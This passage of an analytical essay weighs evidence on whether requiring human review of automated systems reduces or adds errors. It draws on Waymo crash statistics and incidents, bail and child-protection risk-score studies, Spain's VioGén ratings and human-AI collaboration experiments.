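The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average does not make a car "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to ask how the car compares with how well a person could drive. Waymo has modelled an attentive, sober driver for its internal tests, but it can't calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers of the latest models and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

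The outcome objection should compare driverless cars with whoever would otherwise have driven the trip. For someone who hails a robotaxi, that is often a taxi or Uber driver, who may well be more careful than average. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles, too few to reveal much about serious injuries. Nobody has yet made this comparison on the scale of the later studies.

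Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the crashed Waymos had no occupants, and that this lowers the injury rate, since an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. But this can't account for most of the gain, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the dashboard also shows 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments.

Quartz reports that analysts also point out that the cars keep to city roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's main cities have little snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways. So the record supports claims about Waymo's cars on dry urban streets in the American South and West, but it isn't enough to justify abolishing human driving in a snowy state such as Minnesota.

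Driverless cars still get some help from people. A Waymo that can't interpret its surroundings can ask a remote agent for information. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked whether the bus's signals were on, according to preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The crash record therefore covers machine driving with occasional human help. That help doesn't justify requiring a driver in every car, because remote agents don't approve each manoeuvre, and in this case the mistake was the agent's.

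### The cost of waiting

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled the effects of waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. According to Waymo's summary, RAND found that releasing cars that crash only slightly less than people do would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

Whether releasing driverless cars early saves lives overall depends on how long it delays better ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that driverless cars could take over trips on which human drivers now kill 100 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 10 lives a year, so waiting ten years for better ones would mean 100 more deaths. If cars that are 90% safer would arrive after ten years in either case, early release causes no extra deaths later. But if an early crash turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars, each year of delay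 would mean 90 more deaths, and a delay of little more than a year would cancel the whole gain.

That danger turned out to be real. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver aboard, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. Waymo meanwhile expanded city by city, and its measured safety advantage is large. With Waymo, regulators now have to decide what to do about cars with a good average safety record and some known faults, rather than whether to release a barely better car, as in RAND's model.

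### Stopped buses and closed lanes

One of those faults concerns school buses, which American drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct it. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations it was reviewing came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

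The other fault has led to something close to a legal requirement for a human driver. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The company has since stopped freeway rides everywhere and continues its freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

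The department argues that the cars are an "imminent hazard" to people working in construction zones, and that the incidents recurred after Waymo took corrective action over similar ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo answers that the recent incidents in these zones involved no injuries or collisions. A critic could add that passengers who lose a driverless ride will mostly travel with human drivers, who also make mistakes around roadworks.

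But the critic can't yet show that the order causes deaths. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison with human drivers, so the objection's first premise is unproven on freeways, however good the company's record is on city streets. The order also ends once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, which makes it much more like the "slower pace" that Pope Leo defends than a permanent ban.

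People also disagree about how safe the machine must be. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, thinks driverless cars should meet "a higher standard", according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people have expected these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. One good reason for Sumwalt's view is that cars running the same software share its faults, as would hospitals that relied on a single program. A successful repair also reaches thousands of cars at once, but the school-bus case shows that the first repair may fail.

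### The people whom a machine kills

Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city and that a driverless fleet would kill 20, 15 of whom would have lived if people had gone on driving. The fleet then saves 95 people and kills 15 others. A critic of the human-driver rule counts a net 80 lives saved. An opponent may reply that killing 15 people is worse than failing to save 95, and that we can't simply subtract one number from the other.

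The opponent relies on a distinction that many moral traditions accept, between causing a death and allowing one. It explains why a surgeon may not kill a healthy man to give his organs to five dying patients. But it gives a regulator little reason to insist on human drivers. Other people kill many of the 100 who die in the example, some through the drunkenness and speeding that the Catholic Catechism condemns, and none of the 100 die because somebody failed to rescue them. The regulator allows killings either way, and permitting driverless cars replaces those by human drivers with a smaller number by machines.

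The distinction counts more against the company, since its cars cause the deaths. If a careless repair caused a death, Waymo couldn't excuse it by pointing to lives saved elsewhere, just as a surgeon couldn't excuse a careless operation by citing his good results. But this doesn't make it wrong for the company to run its cars. Everyone who drives to work puts other people at a small risk of death, and we accept this within limits. A company that imposes a smaller risk per mile doesn't seem to be doing anything worse.

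The organ case also differs because the surgeon chooses his victim, whereas nobody can say beforehand who the 15 will be. If the machines lower everyone's risk, each person has a reason to want them, including those who later die. Even afterwards it may be unclear whether a human driver would have spared the victim. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school, causing only minor injuries. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports Waymo's claims that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph and that, according to its model, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough for a street full of children. Waymo's model starts when the child appeared,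 and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

The argument that relies on everyone's risk being lower fails if the machines make some people less safe. They might, for instance, protect passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk. So far the figures show no such shift in risk. On its dashboard Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues did find a crash rate for cyclists 19% above that of human drivers, but it is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high.

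These groups are broad, and a smaller one could be worse off without affecting the averages much. By 1 December 2025, the Austin school district had counted 20 citations against Waymo for illegally passing school buses. The district says Waymo refused its request to stop operating there while pupils were getting on and off, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Asked about the federal investigation, Waymo cited its overall record, including one-twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians. That record is relevant to whether the city should have driverless cars, but it doesn't show whether children are safer at the bus stop.

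Waymos may be worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Land Line reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo in January, so human drivers endanger these pupils too. To compare the two, someone would need to count how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus and how often it drives past. If Waymos are worse, the outcome objection would support the district's request, because its first premise would be false at those stops and hours.

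## Bail and child protection: fewer errors about people's future conduct

A judge deciding whether a defendant may go home before trial has to guess what that person will do next, whereas a mammogram shows a tumour that is already there and a car brakes for something already on the road. Police make a similar guess about a husband when they decide how closely to protect his wife from him. A risk score is a statistical version of such a guess. *Precision justice* describes how these tools compare someone's details with the records of people "like" them. If a defendant's risk of rearrest is 30%, about 30 in 100 people with similar records were arrested again after their release, but the score can't show whether he will be.

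*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, finds that most of these tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The pretrial tools it covers tell a defendant who will get into trouble from one who won't between 64% and 73% of the time, slightly better than the 63% that Epic's sepsis program achieved with patients. That is a modest record, but the outcome objection requires only that the tools do better than judges.

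### New York's bail judges

The classic evidence that algorithms can predict people's conduct with fewer errors than judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of New York City bail records by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. The researchers trained an algorithm on the records and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. If it jailed as many people as the judges did, crime fell by up to 24.7%. If it allowed as much crime as the judges did, it jailed up to 41.9% fewer people. A city could have either result or a mixture, but not both in full. The algorithm could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

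The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of risk instead of concentrating on dangerous defendants. Judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

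"Crime" in the headline figures mostly means failing to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues also report reductions in violent crime, but a 25% fall in missed court dates prevents almost no deaths, because f in the earlier formula for avoidable deaths is practically zero for them. The study is therefore good evidence for the objection's first premise, that the machine makes fewer errors, but much weaker evidence for the third, that the errors kill or injure people.

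### The defendants whom nobody released

Any comparison of this kind faces the selective-labels problem. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or rob a shop, so nobody observes what he would have done if released. The data therefore lack outcomes for the defendants whom judges considered most dangerous.

Judges see things that aren't in the data, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse, so researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age and record. Suppose two men have identical records and a judge jails only the one who threatens a witness in the courtroom. If the other man then behaves well, researchers who make this assumption will count both as safe, and releasing both, as an algorithm would have done, will seem better than the judge's decision.

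Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because New York assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 70. Because assignment is random, both see the same mix of people. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they know, and let the algorithm jail the 20 with the highest scores. They then compare failures among the remaining 70 with failures among the strict judge's 70. Both methods have jailed 30 people, and the researchers know how everyone in the two released groups behaved.

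This doesn't help with the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under a range of assumptions about what the judges had seen. The 41.9% result probably depends more on these assumptions than the 24.7% result does, because achieving it requires releasing many people whom most judges kept in jail.

Judges may also have aims other than preventing crime. A judge who releases a risky defendant so the defendant can keep his job may have judged the risk correctly. The researchers chose bail partly because the law told these judges to consider only flight or rearrest, and the gains held up when they allowed for judges' possible concern about employment and marriage. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges made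 systematic prediction errors. Replacing these judges' decisions where they made such errors improved the results. Replacing every human decision had mixed results, and whether they were better overall depended on the weight given to avoiding jail compared with preventing crime.

Experiments with ordinary people also favour the algorithms on balance. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that people and algorithms did about equally well on one set of defendants, while algorithms did better on three others. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told after each guess whether they were right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, but they have training and information that the participants lacked, so the experiments are weaker evidence about judges than the New York data.

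### A trial in Wisconsin

Newer field evidence points the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues in September 2025, reports a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely known tool that uses nine factors about a defendant's age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns its scores into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail. The judge received the PSA's output only in randomly selected cases.

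No court let the formula decide alone, and nobody had observed how the defendants who had to post bail would have behaved without it. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst that the formula could have done. They concluded that the formula alone would have made more errors than the judge, in particular by requiring cash bail more often from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. In 943 cases that the judge decided without the PSA, the formula recommended cash bail for 344 defendants and the judge required it for 238, according to an earlier version of the study (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The formula's error rate was clearly higher for missed court dates and for new violent crime.

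This is a setback for the objection, though a limited one. According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the trial followed a single judge. That judge may have been unusually good. The formula was also set to be strict. A rule that demands cash from 36% of defendants will usually produce more false alarms than a judge who demands it from 25%, even if both are equally good at identifying risky defendants. Another county could set a higher cut-off. The New York study avoided this problem by comparing the algorithm and the judges at the same jailing rate.

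The two studies are compatible, since Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm was much more sophisticated than the PSA. But they tested their algorithm in a simulation, whereas American courts use the PSA. A critic who wants judges to defer to a score needs evidence about the score the court would have, at the cut-off the court would apply.

### What counts as an error

Errors about people's future conduct are harder to define than a missed cancer on a scan, partly because researchers usually record arrests or convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 100 people on release, 30 of whom commit a new crime. If police catch 20 of the 30 in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood and only 10 in the other, the data will show twice the risk in the first. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would still be wrong about crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi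 therefore have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol.

A false alarm about a defendant also does a different kind of harm from one in breast screening. An unnecessary biopsy is done for the sake of the patient's own health, but a man jailed because of a mistaken forecast loses his liberty, and perhaps his job, for the safety of other people. A single error rate doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed offences. If fewer than 5% of defendants would reoffend, a program that predicted good behaviour for everyone would be right more than 95% of the time but prevent no offences. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on values as well as data, as it does with recalls in breast screening.

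A score also cannot be fair in every sense when groups are arrested at different rates. The table shows an invented tool applied to two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, it flags 75% of those who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags | 625 | 250 |
| Of these, people who would not have been rearrested | 250 | 100 |
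| Share of all harmless people whom the tool flags | 50% | 12.5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. Changing the tool to equalise that risk would make a flag mean different things in the two groups. This conflict follows from arithmetic, and it applies to judges' forecasts as well.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If police protect a woman well because her score is high, her husband may never reach her, and the score will look like a false alarm.

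Child protection combines these difficulties. A missed case can end in a child's death, and a false alarm can bring investigators into a harmless family. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has scored calls about suspected abuse or neglect with software that estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Caseworkers and courts decide on removal, so a tool could predict it very well by reproducing their habits, including the bad ones. A child who stays at home and suffers undiscovered abuse counts as a success. Greater accuracy in predicting removal therefore doesn't by itself show that more children are safe.

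### VioGén and the women it rated at low risk

Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers ask her a series of questions, and the program turns the answers into a rating from no risk to extreme risk. The rating helps determine what protection she gets, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so her life can depend on it.

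Some of the failures ended in killings. VioGén rated Lobna Hemid at low risk, and her husband murdered her, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 747*. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a 2018 case in which a father killed two girls, Nerea and Martina, while they were staying with him, after the system had classed the case as low risk. In January 2025, the month in which the government announced an overhaul of the program, a woman named Lina reported threats from her former partner. The program rated her at medium risk, and three weeks later she was killed, allegedly by the same man, according to NDTV's *Police Algorithm Said Woman Faces 'Medium' Risk, She Was Killed Weeks Later* (2025).

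Partners or former partners killed at least 247 women between 2007 and 2024 after a VioGén assessment, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which reprints a New York Times investigation. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had a rating of negligible or low risk.

The ratings still seem to have had some predictive value. About 83% of the 92,000 women in active cases were rated in the lowest categories. If the ratings had carried no information, about 81 of the 98 women killed should have had low ratings too. Only 55 did, which implies that women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed as women with low ones. This estimate is rough, because the mix of ratings may have changed over the years. It may also understate how well the program can detect risk, since women with higher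 ratings got more protection.

The program could separate higher from lower risk and still miss most of the women who died. Killings are so rare, perhaps one a year for every 6,000 active cases, that even a good score will leave many future victims in the large group rated as safe. Police can't guard 92,000 women around the clock. Lowering the threshold would protect some of the women the program now misses, but it would spread the same number of officers over many more cases.

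The outcome objection needs an estimate of how many women would have died if officers had relied on their own judgment, and that estimate is missing. Officers could depart from the rating but accepted it 95% of the time, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law, so their record with the program is little guide to how they would do without it. AlgorithmWatch reports that almost nobody believes things would be better without VioGén, which may be right but is an opinion. In 2018 the interior ministry did not take up an offer from the auditing group Eticas to examine the system confidentially and for free, according to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Critics of human judgment can't count VioGén as a success on this evidence, and its failures don't show that unaided officers would have saved more women.

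### Mercy and the hope that people can change

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV gives a reason for human judgment that would hold even if algorithms made no errors. Paragraph 102 warns against fully delegating sensitive decisions to systems that do not know "compassion, mercy, forgiveness, and above all, the hope that people are able to change". In paragraph 103 he argues that when an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody is responsible for the choice, excluding vulnerable people looks neutral and becomes difficult to challenge. His examples are employment, credit, public services and reputation. He doesn't mention bail there, but a decision to jail someone is surely at least as sensitive as a decision about a loan.

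He identifies a real weakness of risk scores. The PSA relies on age and criminal history, so a defendant can't lower his score by proving that he has left a gang or stopped drinking. A judge can at least listen to him. But a score doesn't imply that people never change. A 30% risk means that most people with similar records stayed out of trouble, and a tool that gives older defendants lower scores reflects how many people give up crime as they age.

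Mercy has a clearer place in sentencing and parole than in bail hearings. We usually call it mercy when someone treats a guilty person less harshly than he deserves. A defendant at a bail hearing hasn't been convicted, so there is nothing yet to forgive, and he can demand release as a matter of justice if the grounds for jailing him are weak. The hope that people can change applies at every stage, but at a bail hearing it is hard to separate from a forecast of what the defendant will do, which researchers can test.

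Mercy doesn't obviously require a human decision in every case. A legislature could tell courts to ignore convictions more than ten years old, or to jail only people at very high risk, and a program could apply both rules. In paragraph 103 the pope describes compassion, mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions", which suggests that laws can express them. As a defender of the non-delegation teaching will answer, no rule can foresee every person who deserves an exception, but a right of appeal to a human being would deal with part of the problem. The pope condemns systems that exclude people "without the possibility of appeal" in paragraph 104, and in paragraph 105 he calls for someone who can justify a decision and remedy the harm it causes. Neither paragraph requires a person to make the first decision every time. However, someone who wins an appeal after a week in jail has still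 lost the week, and people without a good lawyer may never appeal.

Mercy towards a defendant may also harm other people. In the New York data, a judge who released 100 people with a 75% risk instead of 100 with a 48% risk could expect about 27 more failures, mostly missed court dates but also some crimes with victims, while showing leniency to the same number of people. A person may forgive a wrong done to himself, but a judge who takes a chance on a violent husband is risking the wife's safety. In the Spanish cases, compassion for the wife is a reason to distrust the hope that he has changed. A critic can add that the algorithm would have freed many people whom New York's judges kept in jail, without increasing crime.

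Defenders may reply that this isn't mercy, because the algorithm releases people for being low-risk and offers nothing to the man with a 75% risk. If mercy means hoping for someone against the odds, they are right that sorting people by their odds can't replace it. But then they have to accept openly that such mercy leads to more victims, and say how many more they would accept.

They also have to show that human judges provide it, and the evidence is discouraging. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the New York study, describes a justice system where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random. In Virginia, judges who departed from a risk score tended to be more lenient to married and employed offenders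 and gave Black offenders longer sentences, which looks more like sympathy for people who already have advantages than mercy.

Judges may not look closely at the person. In an experiment on bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best predicted the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges, and a later study of two British courts found the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate New York's judges, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. When the judges departed from their usual patterns in individual cases, whether out of mercy or because of their mood, they made the results worse on average.

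Mercy is still valuable to the people who receive it, and judges with more time for each hearing might show it more evenly. But a court that lets only humans decide bail for the sake of mercy should check who receives it. If the same kinds of people are always left out, human judgment isn't providing what the pope's argument depends on.

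## Whether a human check adds errors or removes them

The outcome objection's second premise is that people more often overrule a machine when it is right than correct it when it is wrong. Whether this happens depends on how accurate the machine is and how good people are at spotting its mistakes.

### When an override helps

Consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Overriding a wrong answer makes it right, and overriding a right answer makes it wrong. Let e be the machine's error rate, w the share of its wrong answers that a reviewer overrides, and r the share of its right answers that she overrides. The error rate after her review is:

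e(1 − w) + (1 − e)r

The first part counts the machine's errors that she lets through, and the second counts the errors that she adds. The total is lower than e only if:

w ÷ r > (1 − e) ÷ e

In other words, a check removes errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

Suppose the machine errs in 10% of cases, and the reviewer overrides 40% of its wrong answers and 8% of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 40 of the machine's 100 errors but spoils 72 of its 900 right answers. That leaves 132 errors, a rate of 13.2%. She has some skill, since she is five times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but with a machine this accurate that ratio must exceed nine for her to reduce errors. The table shows the same reviewer's effect on the error rate with a less accurate machine and a more accurate one.

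| Machine's error rate | Ratio she must exceed | Error rate after her check |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.7 | 22.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 13.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 9.0% |

Even a reviewer who caught every error made by the best of these machines wouldn't improve on it, because her mistaken overrides would leave an error rate of 7.8%. This is a problem for a rule that always requires a human check, because a reviewer who improves on today's software may do worse than its successor would alone, unless she also learns to overrule it less.

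A reviewer who overrides the machine every time she disagrees gains nothing from it, because the final answer is always her own and her error rate stays the same. Together they can make fewer errors than either would alone only if she overrides the machine in some disagreements and defers to it in others.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which may be unfair to the reviewer. Suppose the machine declares 1,000 patients healthy and is wrong about 20 of them. The same reviewer finds 8 of the 20 but sends about 78 healthy people for unnecessary tests, so she adds many more errors than she removes. But if missing the disease is ten times as harmful as a needless test, the required ratio falls from 49 to 4.9, and her ratio of five just exceeds it. A check can therefore increase the number of errors and still prevent deaths. The reverse is also possible, when a reviewer sends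 home a patient whom the machine correctly flagged.

In Doctronic's prescribing pilot in Utah, a second doctor upheld fewer than half of the first doctors' objections. If we take the second doctor's view as correct, the overrides would have added errors overall. But the overrides also caught some renewals that both doctors thought inappropriate, and wrongly delaying a renewal usually does less harm than wrongly supplying a drug, unless the patient then goes without a medicine he needs.

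### Experiments that tested people, machines and both together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations between average scores), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23). More than 95% of the systems had a human check, with a person making the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

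The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone, beating people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the two together performed 0.54 worse than the AI alone. The second result favours the critic, because the outcome objection concerns only tasks on which the AI is better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so even with its help they made four more errors per 100 cases than the AI would have made alone. On classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also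 worse at judging when to trust the AI.

The most recent of these experiments appeared in June 2023, so they are out of date as evidence about AI. They may also underestimate how well people can perform. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments. In a typical experiment, participants had no practice, worked through about 30 cases in a single session and never learned whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case.

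Berger and colleagues found that combinations tended to do better with such feedback (g = 0.12, against −0.17 without it), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so something else may explain the difference. People plausibly learn when to trust a machine by seeing how its answers turn out, but reviewers of grave decisions often don't see this. A radiologist may hear about a missed cancer two years later or never, and a bail judge can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

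The best-known medical experiment is also old, dating from late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Brodeur and colleagues later used the doctors' scores from this trial for their comparison with o1-preview on unreleased cases.

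The trial didn't test a human check in the usual sense, because GPT-4 did not present a diagnosis for the doctors to approve, so the result doesn't establish that they threw away most of what it could have given them. They had to decide what to ask it, and only 8 of the 50 used such software weekly or more. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 before testing it alone. The score also rewarded a full written account of the reasoning, as one of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the trial rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one, and that nobody tested why the doctors failed to match it. Their failure would support the second premise only if they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and they may instead have asked poor questions.

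Goh and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients without a doctor, since here too clinicians had prepared the cases.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

The most direct evidence for the second premise outside the laboratory comes from a study of bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

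Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. This avoids the problem in the Wisconsin trial, where the formula was stricter than the judge. They still had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, which they did by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

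The judges' overrides made the results worse. Among the people they released, the share who missed a court date or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The results were similar for new violent crime alone, so this study bears more directly on avoidable deaths than the New York figures on missed court dates.

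The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference was probably in how they used facts that the score left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events, jailing more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

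A court might therefore want to let only the better judges override the score. But Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of better judges more reliably than they could tell which judges these were, because the figures for individual judges are imprecise. The better judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

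Defenders of human judgment can fairly object that these judges had little chance to exercise it. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. A judge with an hour and a well-prepared defence lawyer might do much better. Still, this was the actual system in a big city, which suggests that a law reserving the decision to a human doesn't guarantee that anyone looks closely at the defendant.

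Judges also have reasons to follow or reject a score that are unrelated to its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before their own contested elections, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She thinks a recommendation may change the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice presumably has less to fear if the person commits a crime.

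### Child-protection teams that kept the final word

The best evidence on the other side comes from a county in Colorado, where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial there with 4,681 children. For some families, but not others, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that, like Allegheny County's, predicted removal from home. Teams could ignore the score, but they recorded looking at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

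Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about three fewer per 100 children. That result falls slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets the standard (p = 0.046). The evidence is moderate, but the objection is about lives lost, and few studies of human checks measure an outcome as close to that as injuries to children.

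The workers got these results by choosing different children to investigate, not by obeying the score. They investigated about the same number of families as before, and no more of the children with high scores. Children the teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than those they turned down without the score. Among the children who were investigated, about 11% were found to have injuries, compared with 6% without the score.

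Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it summarised the family's history and left the team free to think about the new report. The software didn't use that report, so a child with no history could get a low score even when the caller described clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. Likewise, a complaint that didn't amount to abuse could get a high score if the child had a long history. A team that followed the score blindly would have made serious mistakes in both cases. The discussion notes offer some support for this explanation, since teams with the score wrote more often about who had custody and what had changed in the family.

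This supports the weak form of the outcome objection and, less directly, counts against the strong form. No group of families had the software decide alone, because that was neither legal nor practical, so Grimon and Mills simulated such a policy. They concluded that workers with the score would probably do better than the score alone, and treat Hispanic and poor families more fairly. That seems likely for a program that can't read the complaint, but less certain for modern language models, which can.

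A second trial, in Northampton County, also left the decision to people. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that, unlike the Colorado teams, supervisors who saw a risk score did act more on high scores, providing more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk. They also report fewer later reports of maltreatment among the children referred to these supervisors. Some of that fall may be because more children had left the homes where people had reported abuse.

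*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes a trial that did take the decision away from people, though no lives were at stake. The trial randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up either by their managers or by an algorithm. Analysts with the algorithm's lists completed 5 percentage points fewer of their cases on time. A better algorithm might have outperformed the managers, but the trial shows that removing human discretion can make results worse in a working office, even if it often improves them in experiments.

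### Reviewers who stop looking

People who object to human checks often complain, with reason, that reviewers accept whatever the machine recommends. But a reviewer who approves everything has w and r both equal to zero, so she wastes time and leaves the error rate at e. The second premise is true only of reviewers who overrule the machine too much or in the wrong cases.

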